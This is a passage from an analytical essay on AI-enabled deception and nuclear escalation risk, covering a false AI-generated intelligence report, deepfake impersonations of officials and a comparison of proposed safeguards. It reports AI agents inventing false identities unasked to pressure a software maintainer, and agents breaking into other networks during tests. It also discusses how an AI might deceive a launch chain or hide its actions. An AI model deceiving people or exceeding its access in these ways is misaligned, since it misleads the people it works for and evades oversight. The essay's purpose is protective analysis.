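A few days later three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). Their letter also cited reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. The letter cites only public reports, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* points out that nothing the senators released independently establishes either failure. Warner and Reed may well know more than they can publish, because they are the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence and armed services committees.

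The letter differs from the press accounts on one detail, the Pacific command's role. The senators wrote that the command had distributed the false intelligence. In the accounts based on CNN's reporting, the command supplied the information about the manifest, and an analyst whose exact unit is unclear wrote the report. The ship's name, the date and the true cargo are not public either. An inspector general with access to the records could settle most of these questions.

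One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". That was one person's judgement, and Perfil is right that there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether a boarding would have led to fighting. Biddle (2026) goes further in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writing that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required China to respond with force, both governments to keep escalating, and one of them to use nuclear weapons, and nobody has shown that any of these steps was likely. Biddle's other point, that the mistake happened despite direct human supervision, is better supported.

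Chinese comment has been restrained. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who call for ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises. One of them, Tian Feng, recommends checking information against several sources, a long-standing practice in intelligence work. The article contains no statement from the Chinese government.

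More errors of this kind seem likely. One of CNN's sources said the ship was not an isolated case, and officials said there is no single standard for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it. TechRadar reported that more than 1.3 million defence personnel used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform within five months. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI adds to the pressure to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily.

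In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after it entered service. The Pentagon office that helps teach staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The GAO survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects and was not about the Chinese ship.

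### False ministers and a false chief of staff

Impersonators have to get past a check on identity, which nobody had to do in the ship case. In September 2024 the office of Senator Ben Cardin, who then chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, received an email that seemed to come from Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's foreign minister until earlier that month. The email asked for a video call. The man on the call looked and sounded like Kuleba, whom Cardin had met before.

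The caller then asked politically loaded questions about the coming American election and pressed Cardin to say whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russian territory. Cardin and his staff thought this was out of character, ended the call and contacted the State Department, which confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba. Senate security officials later warned other offices that the attempt stood out for its technical sophistication.

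Cardin became suspicious because of what the caller wanted, not because of the face or voice, and an outside check then confirmed that the caller was an impersonator. A more patient impersonator might have talked about ordinary business and learned more about an influential senator's views on a sensitive subject. Cardin's staff could have called Kuleba back on a known number before the meeting, a precaution that President Zardari's aides also skipped in 2008.

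In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that someone had been impersonating Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, in messages and calls to senators, governors and business executives. Some recipients heard a voice like hers, which government officials thought was AI-generated. Wiles told associates that someone had hacked the contacts on her personal phone, which would explain how the impersonator knew whom to call.

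The impersonator asked one member of Congress for a list of people whom the president could pardon, and asked someone else for a cash transfer. The pardon request was clever because a White House might want such a list, and drawing one up would have seemed harmless. Some recipients took the requests seriously at first. They became suspicious because the calls did not come from Wiles's number, the messages were more formal than her usual style and sometimes ungrammatical, and the impersonator asked questions about Trump that Wiles could have answered herself.

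A few weeks later, someone opened an account in the name of Secretary of State Marco Rubio on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. According to a State Department cable obtained by the Washington Post, the impersonator contacted at least five people: three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress. At least two received AI-generated voicemails, and another got a text inviting them to talk on Signal. The department thought the aim was probably to get information or access to accounts. Officials told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated, but public reports don't cover who first noticed the impersonation or how.

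A Signal message from Rubio was plausible because senior officials used the app. In March 2025 the national security adviser accidentally added the editor of The Atlantic to a Signal group in which Rubio, Wiles and others discussed an imminent attack on Yemen. The editor read their messages for several days, and nobody in the group asked who he was. This carelessness involved no deception, but it shows how weak identity checks can be when officials communicate outside their formal systems.

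Some impersonators have also succeeded. In February 2025 callers posing as Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, or as members of his staff asked wealthy business people for money, supposedly to free kidnapped Italian journalists. The supposed need for secrecy gave the victims a reason not to consult anyone. At least one of them, Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million after hearing what seemed to be the minister's voice. Police later traced the money to an account in the Netherlands and froze it.

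A year earlier, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong had received a message about a secret transaction and suspected fraud. The employee then joined a video call on which everyone else was fake. They looked and sounded like the company's finance chief and several colleagues, so the employee stopped doubting and transferred about $25 million. Agreement among several callers is no evidence that they are real if the same person has faked them all, but familiar faces would naturally reassure someone who was unsure about a single caller.

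Officials assess missile warnings on calls over dedicated lines between known command posts, and joining one is much harder than sending a video link to an office worker. The Arup case is more relevant to a leader's informal calls with foreign counterparts or travelling advisers during a crisis. None of the impersonators discussed here is known to have reached anyone carrying out a nuclear duty, or to have asked for anything close to a nuclear order. Wiles's and Rubio's impersonators seem to have wanted lists, money or access to accounts, which people hand over far more easily.

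### Fakes in the fighting between India and Pakistan

On 7 May 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan. The two nuclear-armed states exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. During the fighting, social media filled with false videos, many of them old footage or clips from computer games.

One AI-altered video showed Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, apparently admitting that Pakistan had lost two fighter jets. It drew about 700,000 views before fact-checkers exposed it, and several Indian news outlets repeated the claim. The fake used footage from an earlier press conference, so people who knew the original could show what had changed. Pakistan's air force had its own count of its aircraft, so the video could not have misled it, but Indian politicians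 and television viewers had no such count.

At least one fake reached a senior official. On 15 May Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's foreign minister, told the Senate that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called the Pakistani air force the undisputed king of the skies. He was relying on a fabricated front page, apparently made with AI, that contained spelling mistakes. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn exposed it. The foreign minister sits on the National Command Authority, Pakistan's nuclear committee. But Dar spoke five days after the ceasefire, and the fake flattered his own side instead of warning of an attack. The incident shows that a member of the committee can believe a forgery, but not that a forgery affected the fighting.

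Khawaja Asif, who had answered the invented Israeli nuclear threat in 2016, was defence minister again in 2025. When a CNN interviewer asked him for evidence that Pakistan had shot down five Indian jets, he replied that it was all over social media. India's military chief later acknowledged that India had lost some aircraft but rejected some of Pakistan's claims. Asif was therefore at least partly right about the losses, though social media was a poor source for them.

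The most confusing nuclear signal seems to have come from Pakistan's government itself. On 10 May the military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, but Asif then said none had taken place or was planned. Rumours also spread that Indian missiles had hit a Pakistani nuclear site and caused a radiation leak, until the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, said there had been no leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan. Because the real announcements contradicted each other, a fake one about nuclear weapons would have been hard to distinguish from them.

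There is no public evidence that a synthetic video changed a military decision on either side. The ceasefire followed American diplomacy and a telephone call between the two countries' directors of military operations, who have a dedicated hotline. A hotline lets one military ask the other directly about a false video, but it doesn't stop the video from spreading and is less useful against public anger. A government that knows a video is false may still feel pressure from voters who believe it.

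### A false claim from a real minister

On 23 October 2022 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, telephoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts and told them he was concerned that Ukraine might use a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Almost any identity check would have confirmed that the calls came from him. The United States, Britain and France publicly rejected the allegation as transparently false. Ukraine invited the IAEA to inspect the places Russia had named, and the inspectors found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

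Polina Sinovets, a Ukrainian nuclear scholar, argues that the campaign risked a war between NATO and Russia. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarises her argument that President Putin used deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people or events) and other disinformation to justify in advance a possible Russian use of a tactical nuclear weapon. On her account, he wanted to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while Russia withdrew 20,000 to 30,000 troops from part of the Kherson region. Russia did withdraw the following month, which fits her interpretation but doesn't prove what Putin intended.

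AI's contribution to this campaign was probably modest. The best-known false evidence was a photograph that Russia's foreign ministry posted as proof of Ukrainian preparations. Slovenia's government recognised it as one its radioactive waste agency had taken in 2010 and said it showed smoke detectors. An AI-made image would have no original to find, so the same lie would now be harder to expose this way.

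The governments that Shoigu called still rejected the allegation, mainly because they had their own intelligence and distrusted him, and because inspectors could visit the sites. Calling Shoigu back would not have helped, since he really had made the calls. Inspections took until early November, which was acceptable because the accusation was about future plans. There would have been no time for them if he had claimed that an attack was already under way.

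If Sinovets is right, the false claim was also meant to prepare the world for a Russian nuclear strike rather than to provoke someone else into launching one. A government that intends to use nuclear weapons might use AI to fabricate a pretext, and the people in its own launch chain might believe it. A Russian officer who had seen convincing fake footage of a Ukrainian radiological attack would have less reason to question a genuine order to retaliate.

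### AI agents that deceived people unasked

People were behind the impersonations and probably chose the tactics, but in another case AI agents used false identities without being asked to deceive anyone. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that the agents had used the identities to pressure a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a shared piece of software. The maintainer refused to do what they wanted.

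This is closer to what would worry a nuclear commander than the deception in Payne's war games, where the rules rewarded models for misleading their opponents. An agent can invent people while pursuing an ordinary goal, even if its operator has no hostile plan. False identities can also make a demand from one system seem to come from several independent people, as in the Arup call. The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but one refusal is little evidence of how often others would agree.

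Human deceivers have succeeded with a similar tactic. Around 2022, several accounts that investigators believe were fake spent months complaining that the only maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, was too slow, and urging him to share control. The maintainer, who had been open about being tired and short of time, gradually gave control to a helpful contributor, who later hid a back door in the software. A Microsoft engineer discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that logging in to a computer took about half a second longer than it should.

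A software maintainer can usually refuse a stranger's request, or take a week to consider it, without breaking any rule, but a launch officer who has received a message with the right codes cannot. The officer is also much harder for an AI agent to contact, so the more realistic targets are the contractors and technicians who look after the surrounding software. Their working lives are more like the maintainer's.

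Biddle complains that alarm about AI with bad intentions has drawn attention away from military uses of AI that already cause trouble. He cites agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other companies' networks during tests, and compares them to a guided missile that veers off course after humans launch it. Whether the system that wrote a false message had anything like an intention makes little difference to the person who receives it, but it does affect how long the falsehood lasts. The chatbot in the ship case did not defend its mistake when officials looked at the data, but an agent with a goal might have supplied a second false document.

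### Successful fakes and the public record

Nearly every case here became public because somebody found the falsehood, so the cases cannot show how often deception works. Suppose impersonators contact officials 100 times and succeed 20 times. If 80% of the failures are reported but only 5% of the successes become public, the public will hear about 64 failures and one success, which makes the success rate look like about 1.5% instead of 20%.

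Some evidence suggests that AI-made falsehoods are exposed late. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people had been impersonating senior American officials since April with texts and AI-generated voice messages. In December it said the activity had begun in 2023. Either investigators had connected older incidents to the campaign or victims had taken a long time to come forward. In both cases, the first warning did not cover well over a year of attempts.

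The record can also mislead in the other direction. Most people who get a clumsy fake probably delete it without telling anyone, so the reported attempts are probably more convincing than average. Officials who have fallen for an ordinary hoax may also prefer to blame advanced technology. In 2022 Franziska Giffey, the mayor of Berlin, spoke by video to a fake Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, and her office initially called it a deepfake. Journalists at the broadcaster ARD later found that the hoaxers had probably re-edited a real interview with him.

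AI-made falsehoods are easier to count when they lead to theft than when they only leave someone with a false belief. Arup's employee discovered the fraud by checking with head office, and the missing $25 million would have forced someone to investigate eventually. If Senator Cardin's caller had asked milder questions, there would have been no loss to reveal the deception. Cardin might have remembered an ordinary conversation with Kuleba and repeated what he had heard to colleagues, who would have had no reason to doubt him.

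## Expert assessments and the safeguards they propose

Governments can't learn much from undiscovered deceptions, so they rely partly on experts to judge how an AI might deceive a launch chain and how to stop it. These experts know a lot about missiles, computers and military bureaucracies, but none has seen an AI try to start a nuclear war, and nobody can compare their forecasts with results. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, by Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, describes a 2024 pilot study of whether forecasting is useful for assessing nuclear escalation. The participants worked with invented crises set in 2029, so no real event will show whether forecasts about them were right.

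Expert judgement is more useful for finding weak points than for estimating how likely anyone is to exploit them, because outsiders can check the reasoning behind a claimed weakness but must take a probability estimate mostly on trust.

### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

A three-person team at RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, summarises it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they looked for counterexamples in nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

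They thought nuclear war probably could not cause human extinction. They thought engineered diseases or powerful greenhouse gases could, though this would be very hard to achieve. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and widely spread for the explosions to reach everyone. Fires in the most flammable places would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

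Critics replied that this offers little comfort, because a nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity and still leave survivors. Vermeer would probably agree, since he calls such a war "cataclysmic". Some critics added that survivors would not be safe from an AI that had taken control of society, because it could take as long as it needed to kill them. Others defended RAND for choosing a narrow question and answering it.

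The study provides little evidence about whether deception would work, because the team assumed that the AI could launch every weapon and choose the targets. A faked attack would be more likely to produce a strike from an existing war plan, followed by the other side's response. Extinction would then be even less likely, but the AI's task would be easier. Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep going without humans. An AI that wanted only a nuclear war could do without some of these, because if it deceived a president, the president's own forces would launch the weapons.

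### The president's information and the staff's data

The Nuclear Threat Initiative has looked more closely at deception. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), its researchers interviewed 32 specialists in nuclear security and technology. They report a range of opinions, not a consensus, and usually attribute a worry to "several interviewees" or "one interviewee", so readers can learn what well-informed people worry about but not how many of them share each worry. Some interviewees belonged to the organisation's board or advisory group, whose discussions had helped prompt the study.

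Several interviewees feared that an adversary could feed the president false information, leading to "good decisions based on bad information". It might provoke a mistaken retaliation, or make the president doubt that a real attack was happening or that American forces were ready and loyal. Only the mistaken retaliation would be a launch against a country that had not attacked, but doubts about the forces could also be dangerous, because a president who thinks they might fail later has less reason to wait. One interviewee worried that a polished briefing written by a language model could make a president assume that experienced staff had already judged its contents, much as commanders trusted the false report on the Chinese ship.

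False information could also affect how officials interpret a warning. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Dumbacher (2025) explains that officials trying to verify an attack might check social media, foreign news and leaders' recent statements as well as secret sources. A fake could therefore make a false alarm more believable without anyone tampering with a sensor. Nazir and Imtiaz describe fakes that could have done this during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated alongside fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. Nothing public indicates that either government acted on these fakes.

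Dumbacher concludes that AI could already make leaders see an attack that isn't there, but names no leader who mistook a fake for an attack. The essay's real examples are a fake video from 2022 in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and one from 2023 in which President Putin appeared to announce a full mobilisation. Both misled or might have misled the public.

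*AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, by Stanford researcher Herbert Lin in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, uses three invented scenarios to show how AI could contribute to escalation. They are a crisis over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe, according to a Bulletin newsletter (2026). Drollette writes that AI in these scenarios distorts leaders' perceptions, contaminates intelligence and confuses the signals that nuclear states send each other about their intentions.

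Lin also worries about the number of fakes. In an excerpt published by the Genetic Literacy Project as *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment might lead to an increased risk...* (2026), he writes that analysts would have to treat large numbers of plausible false leads as potentially meaningful. Suppose a team can check 60 reports an hour and normally receives 50. If 500 fakes arrive as well, the team can check only about one report in nine. The deceiver gains even if nobody believes the fakes, because the team no longer has time to check most of the real reports.

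He goes further than the evidence when he writes that synthetic content often has more impact on early assessments and crisis briefings than traditional intelligence. Very few public cases show it affecting such an assessment. His scenarios are useful for finding weak points, but a detailed story can seem more probable than it is. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance of happening.

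Shaw and colleagues' interviewees also worried that a foreign government could target the people who look after the weapons. It could buy or steal the data that phones and apps collect, then use AI to identify nuclear staff and send each of them a tailored message. An employer might not notice that hundreds of staff were receiving these messages, because only the recipient would see a message sent to a private phone.

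Shaw and colleagues write that a computer can learn from 500 actions on social media to predict people's behaviour better than their spouses can. The study they cite was about judging personality, which is very different from predicting whether an officer would give away a code. Much of the harm they describe, such as harassment and distraction, would make it harder for a country to launch its weapons. Profiling would help a forger more if it identified someone with access to authentication codes or the equipment that handles orders.

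### Whether leaders would follow an AI

After the headlines about Payne's war games, the AI Frontiers guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argued that researchers were worrying about the wrong danger. It said political leaders trust their own judgement too much to hand a nuclear decision to a machine or blindly follow its advice. In a democracy, voters would punish anyone who proposed giving AI that decision, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

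The commentary also explains why armed forces have little use for AI in launching nuclear weapons. In conventional war they have to find and strike moving targets quickly and repeatedly, but nuclear planners choose most of their targets in advance.

This is a good argument against the fear that a president will obey a chatbot, but it works only if the president knows the advice comes from a chatbot. With a falsified warning, the president would be trusting military officers and their radars. A forged order would bypass the president. A persuasive AI could pose as a human or influence a briefing that somebody else delivers. The commentary accepts part of this, acknowledging that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers.

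A leader's self-confidence could help a deceiver. Dumbacher suspects that policymakers may believe what they see on their own devices over what an intelligence agency tells them. A leader who is too proud to follow a machine's advice might, for the same reason, refuse to accept that a convincing video is fake.

New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* considers it highly likely that leaders will increasingly use AI to help them make decisions about nuclear weapons. That is compatible with AI Frontiers' main claim, because advice can influence people who don't follow it blindly. The two disagree mainly about priorities. The commentary dismisses bans on AI launch decisions as symbolic and would rather regulate manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which could cut decision time from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten.

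### What each safeguard could stop

The table compares the main proposals. Its entries are judgements, because nobody has publicly tested these safeguards against an AI trying to deceive the people in a launch chain.

| Safeguard | Falsified warning | Forged order | Persuasion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge of human control | Keeps people who might doubt it | Keeps people who check the order | Little effect | Very low |
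| No AI in early warning | Removes one source of error | No effect | No effect | Slower analysis, perhaps more false tracks |
| AI that checks sensors | Good against faults, uncertain against skilled fakes | No effect | No effect | Officers may trust it too much |
| Records of where intelligence came from | Helps with the supporting intelligence | Little effect | Exposes some false sources | Staff time |
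| More time to decide | Strong | Helps if crews use it to confirm | Helps if advisers use it | Slower retaliation |
| A second person's consent | Weak if both see the same data | Strong if the second code is separate | Strong | An order may fail if nobody can reach that person |
| Screening and training | Some help | Helps against insiders | Some help | Less privacy, more doubt about real messages |
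| Crisis hotlines | Some help, mostly before an alarm | Little effect | Expose impersonated foreign leaders | Low, but the other side may lie |

### Promises that humans will decide

In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though Shanahan points out that the agreement is not binding. Section 1638 of the 2025 US defence act calls for keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions. In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but its resolutions do not bind governments.

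The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a February 2025 workshop where thirty specialists discussed what these promises require. They noted that four of the five major nuclear states had made such promises but had not agreed on what human control means in practice. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the workshop and a larger one a year later.

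A state could keep a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons and still launch because of a false warning. Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, separates the dangers of a country's own use of AI from the danger that an adversary will use AI to feed that country's leaders disinformation. Pledges of human control address the country's own use, but they don't prevent an adversary from deceiving the people in control.

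The pledges are still worth having, because a fully automatic system would have nobody like Petrov to doubt its data. They would be more useful if they specified what the person in control must be able to do, such as see the original sensor data, question the officers who supplied it and refuse to act. AI Frontiers may be right that Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would have considered giving the decision to a machine. A promise to give people those powers would require more of both governments, and would probably be harder to negotiate.

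### AI inside the warning system

Dumbacher wants governments to keep AI out of early warning altogether. Nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train a detection system on missile tests, space tracking and synthetic data. Such a system might report a nonexistent attack or assign too much confidence to a wrong result, and its operators might not be able to tell why.

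Participants in the 2025 workshop were less worried. They said AI was already part of early warning and listed this among the lower-stakes uses. They mainly meant older programs that combine data by fixed rules, while Dumbacher worries about language models and systems that learn from examples. A ban would have to define which of these it covers, or the Pentagon might have to remove software it already relies on.

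Some uses of AI could reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is a missile. Northrop Grumman, a defence company, was developing it for the US Space Force in 2024. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or look for odd readings that suggest a faulty sensor. Such a program might have caught the random numbers behind the June 1980 false alarm. However, a deceiver would try to make false data look like a working sensor's readings of a real missile.

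Shaw and colleagues suggest having several different AI models vote on a warning. Voting protects against the models' own errors much better than against errors in their data. If each of three models wrongly reports an attack 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases. But if all three receive the same falsified data, they may well all report the same attack.

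The risk also depends on what the AI is allowed to do. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology to combine information from satellites, radar and other intelligence. If officers saw only the combined result, they would lose the separate sources that showed the November 1979 attack warning was false. An AI that checked each sensor separately, and could only warn officers to doubt a sensor's reading, would preserve that protection. An enemy could still use it to discredit a true warning, but that mistake should be less disastrous than launching on a false one, because enough submarines should survive a real attack to retaliate.

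There is no accepted standard for choosing between these designs. Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no US guidance or measures for assessing proposals to put AI into NC3. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises the second event, which more than 60 people attended a year later. The federation's policy options, which individual participants did not necessarily endorse, include special tests of how AI handles deliberate manipulation and how well people work with it under realistic conditions. The federation also recommends a new review whenever a tool introduced for a minor task moves closer to nuclear decisions.

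### Recording where intelligence came from

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, labels its AI-generated intelligence as machine-generated. Dumbacher wants all American intelligence agencies to follow a common standard. A label like this on the report about the Chinese ship would at least have given commanders a reason to look at the original data sooner.

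Labels work best against honest mistakes, because a deceiver won't label a fake. Digital signatures can help by showing which device or agency issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Like launch codes, though, they can't show that the contents are true. Shaw and colleagues also propose using blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, to prove what data went into training an AI, but even a perfect record would include any false data the developers used.

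Much of what officials look at in a crisis, such as a witness's video or a foreign news report, will have no trustworthy signature. If they ignored all of it, they would lose real information. If almost every intelligence report eventually carries an AI notice, readers may stop paying attention to the notices, as pilots can get used to false alarms.

According to Shaw and colleagues, the RAND researcher Edward Geist expects that planting false data in an adversary's systems will become easier than detecting it. His forecast may be wrong, since defenders can use AI too. If he is right, governments should give priority to safeguards that work even when nobody recognises that the data is false.

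### More time before a decision

One proposed safeguard is to wait before launching. If a warning of an attack is false, no warheads will land, even if nobody has worked out how the warning was faked. Dumbacher suggests requiring a period for intelligence staff to check the information behind a launch decision, because American forces could retaliate even after an attack and "accuracy should take precedence over speed". Current US policy allows a president to wait but doesn't require it.

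If an attack were real, the United States could lose many of its silo missiles while it waited, and the enemy might kill the president before he or she gave an order. A government that planned to wait would therefore need successors and communications that could survive the first strike. A rival that knew about the delay might also see more benefit in attacking the silos, although it would still have to expect retaliation from submarines.

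Waiting half an hour would expose most false reports of missiles already in flight. It would help much less with a false report that an enemy was preparing to attack, because the lack of an attack so far wouldn't disprove it. A government would then need to use the time to find evidence that the deceiver couldn't control, as inspectors did after Russia's "dirty bomb" claim in 2022.

A delay helps against forged orders only if crews are allowed to use it to ask for confirmation. It could also help against persuasion by giving advisers time to find out where the president's new information came from and to dispute it, although an hour would be too short for the effect to wear off on its own.

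Some officials hope AI will give leaders more time by analysing warnings faster. Participants in the 2025 workshop thought it might leave them less time if faster analysis encouraged faster decisions. They pointed out that changes in doctrine could also create time, perhaps with less risk, and that nobody had properly compared the alternatives. At the 2026 event, one panellist said slow human communication can itself calm a crisis. Armed forces that buy AI to act faster may find it hard to preserve this calming effect.

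### A second person's consent

Dumbacher also suggests requiring future presidents to confer with congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike. The leaders could then question a president who had been persuaded to launch one, but the president could still ignore them. Members of Congress have gone further with bills that would require a declaration of war before such a strike, though none has become law.

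These proposals have a major gap. They cover only first strikes, but a president who believes a false warning thinks the other side has already struck, so the order would look like retaliation and the rule would not apply. Congress could close the gap by counting a launch as retaliation only after officials had confirmed a nuclear explosion. That would in effect forbid launch on warning, so it would face the same objections that waiting could allow an attack to destroy missiles and kill the president before a launch.

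A rule that required a second person's consent for every launch would protect against persuasion unless the deceiver persuaded both people. It would do little against a false warning if both relied on the same briefing. It could make orders harder to forge if the second person had a separate code that the Pentagon's command centre did not hold. Otherwise, a thief who obtained the centre's codes would get that one too.

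The second person would also have to be available within minutes. Blair found that key advisers often missed emergency conferences. If the official whose consent was required could be reached 90% of the time, one genuine order in ten would fail or arrive late. If any one of three officials could consent, and each was independently available 90% of the time, the president would reach at least one in 99.9% of cases. But a deceiver would then need to persuade only one of the three, and a president might choose the one most likely to agree.

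### Screening and training

Shaw and colleagues object that the Personnel Reliability Program treats a person's weaknesses as independent of an adversary's actions. An officer who passes every check could meet a patient deceiver online a month later.

In a background paper for the 2026 event, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, argued that the programme would have to expand as AI enters nuclear command. He cites reports of people whose behaviour changed after interacting with AI systems. Supervisors could ask officers about their use of AI companions or unusual new contacts, but officers who fear losing their jobs may hide these. Monitoring their private phones would find more, but it would greatly intrude on their privacy and might make recruitment harder.

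Shirley Ann Jackson, a former university president whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed, suggests planting decoys, invented people who appear to be missile officers, in the data that adversaries collect. If someone contacted the decoys, security staff would learn about a campaign without reading real officers' messages. Decoys might not fool an adversary who already had a good staff list, but they would be much less intrusive than monitoring everyone.

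Dumbacher recommends training analysts to be sceptical of material they can't immediately verify, much as many companies now train staff to be wary of suspicious emails. Phishing tests at West Point suggest that training helps, but that some people still click. Any test of the training should also count the genuine messages that people wrongly reject.

### What a hotline can prove

Shaw and colleagues think governments should give modernising crisis hotlines the same priority and investment as modernising nuclear weapons. Dumbacher wrote in December 2025 that the United States had a hotline to Russia but none to China. However, the American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, though China has not always answered it. According to Axios, the two countries agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents.

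After an alarm, a rival government's denial is weak evidence that no attack is under way, because a government that had launched one might deny it too. Suppose officers think there is a 9% chance that an attack is real. If an innocent government would always deny it, and an attacker would do so 90% of the time, a denial lowers the chance only to about 8%. The rival would need to offer evidence that is harder to fake, and there may be no time for that while missiles appear to be in flight.

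Hotlines are more useful earlier, when one side can explain an exercise, give notice of a rocket launch or say that a video of its general is fake. If an AI or a terrorist group were trying to start a war between two states, both governments would have strong reason to compare what they had seen. They might discover that each had received false evidence about the other, which neither could have worked out alone. For this, the new US–China channel would need staff who answer within minutes, can prove who they are and can reach people who know about nuclear operations. A channel that handles only technical reports about AI would be too far removed from the officers who decide whether a warning is real.
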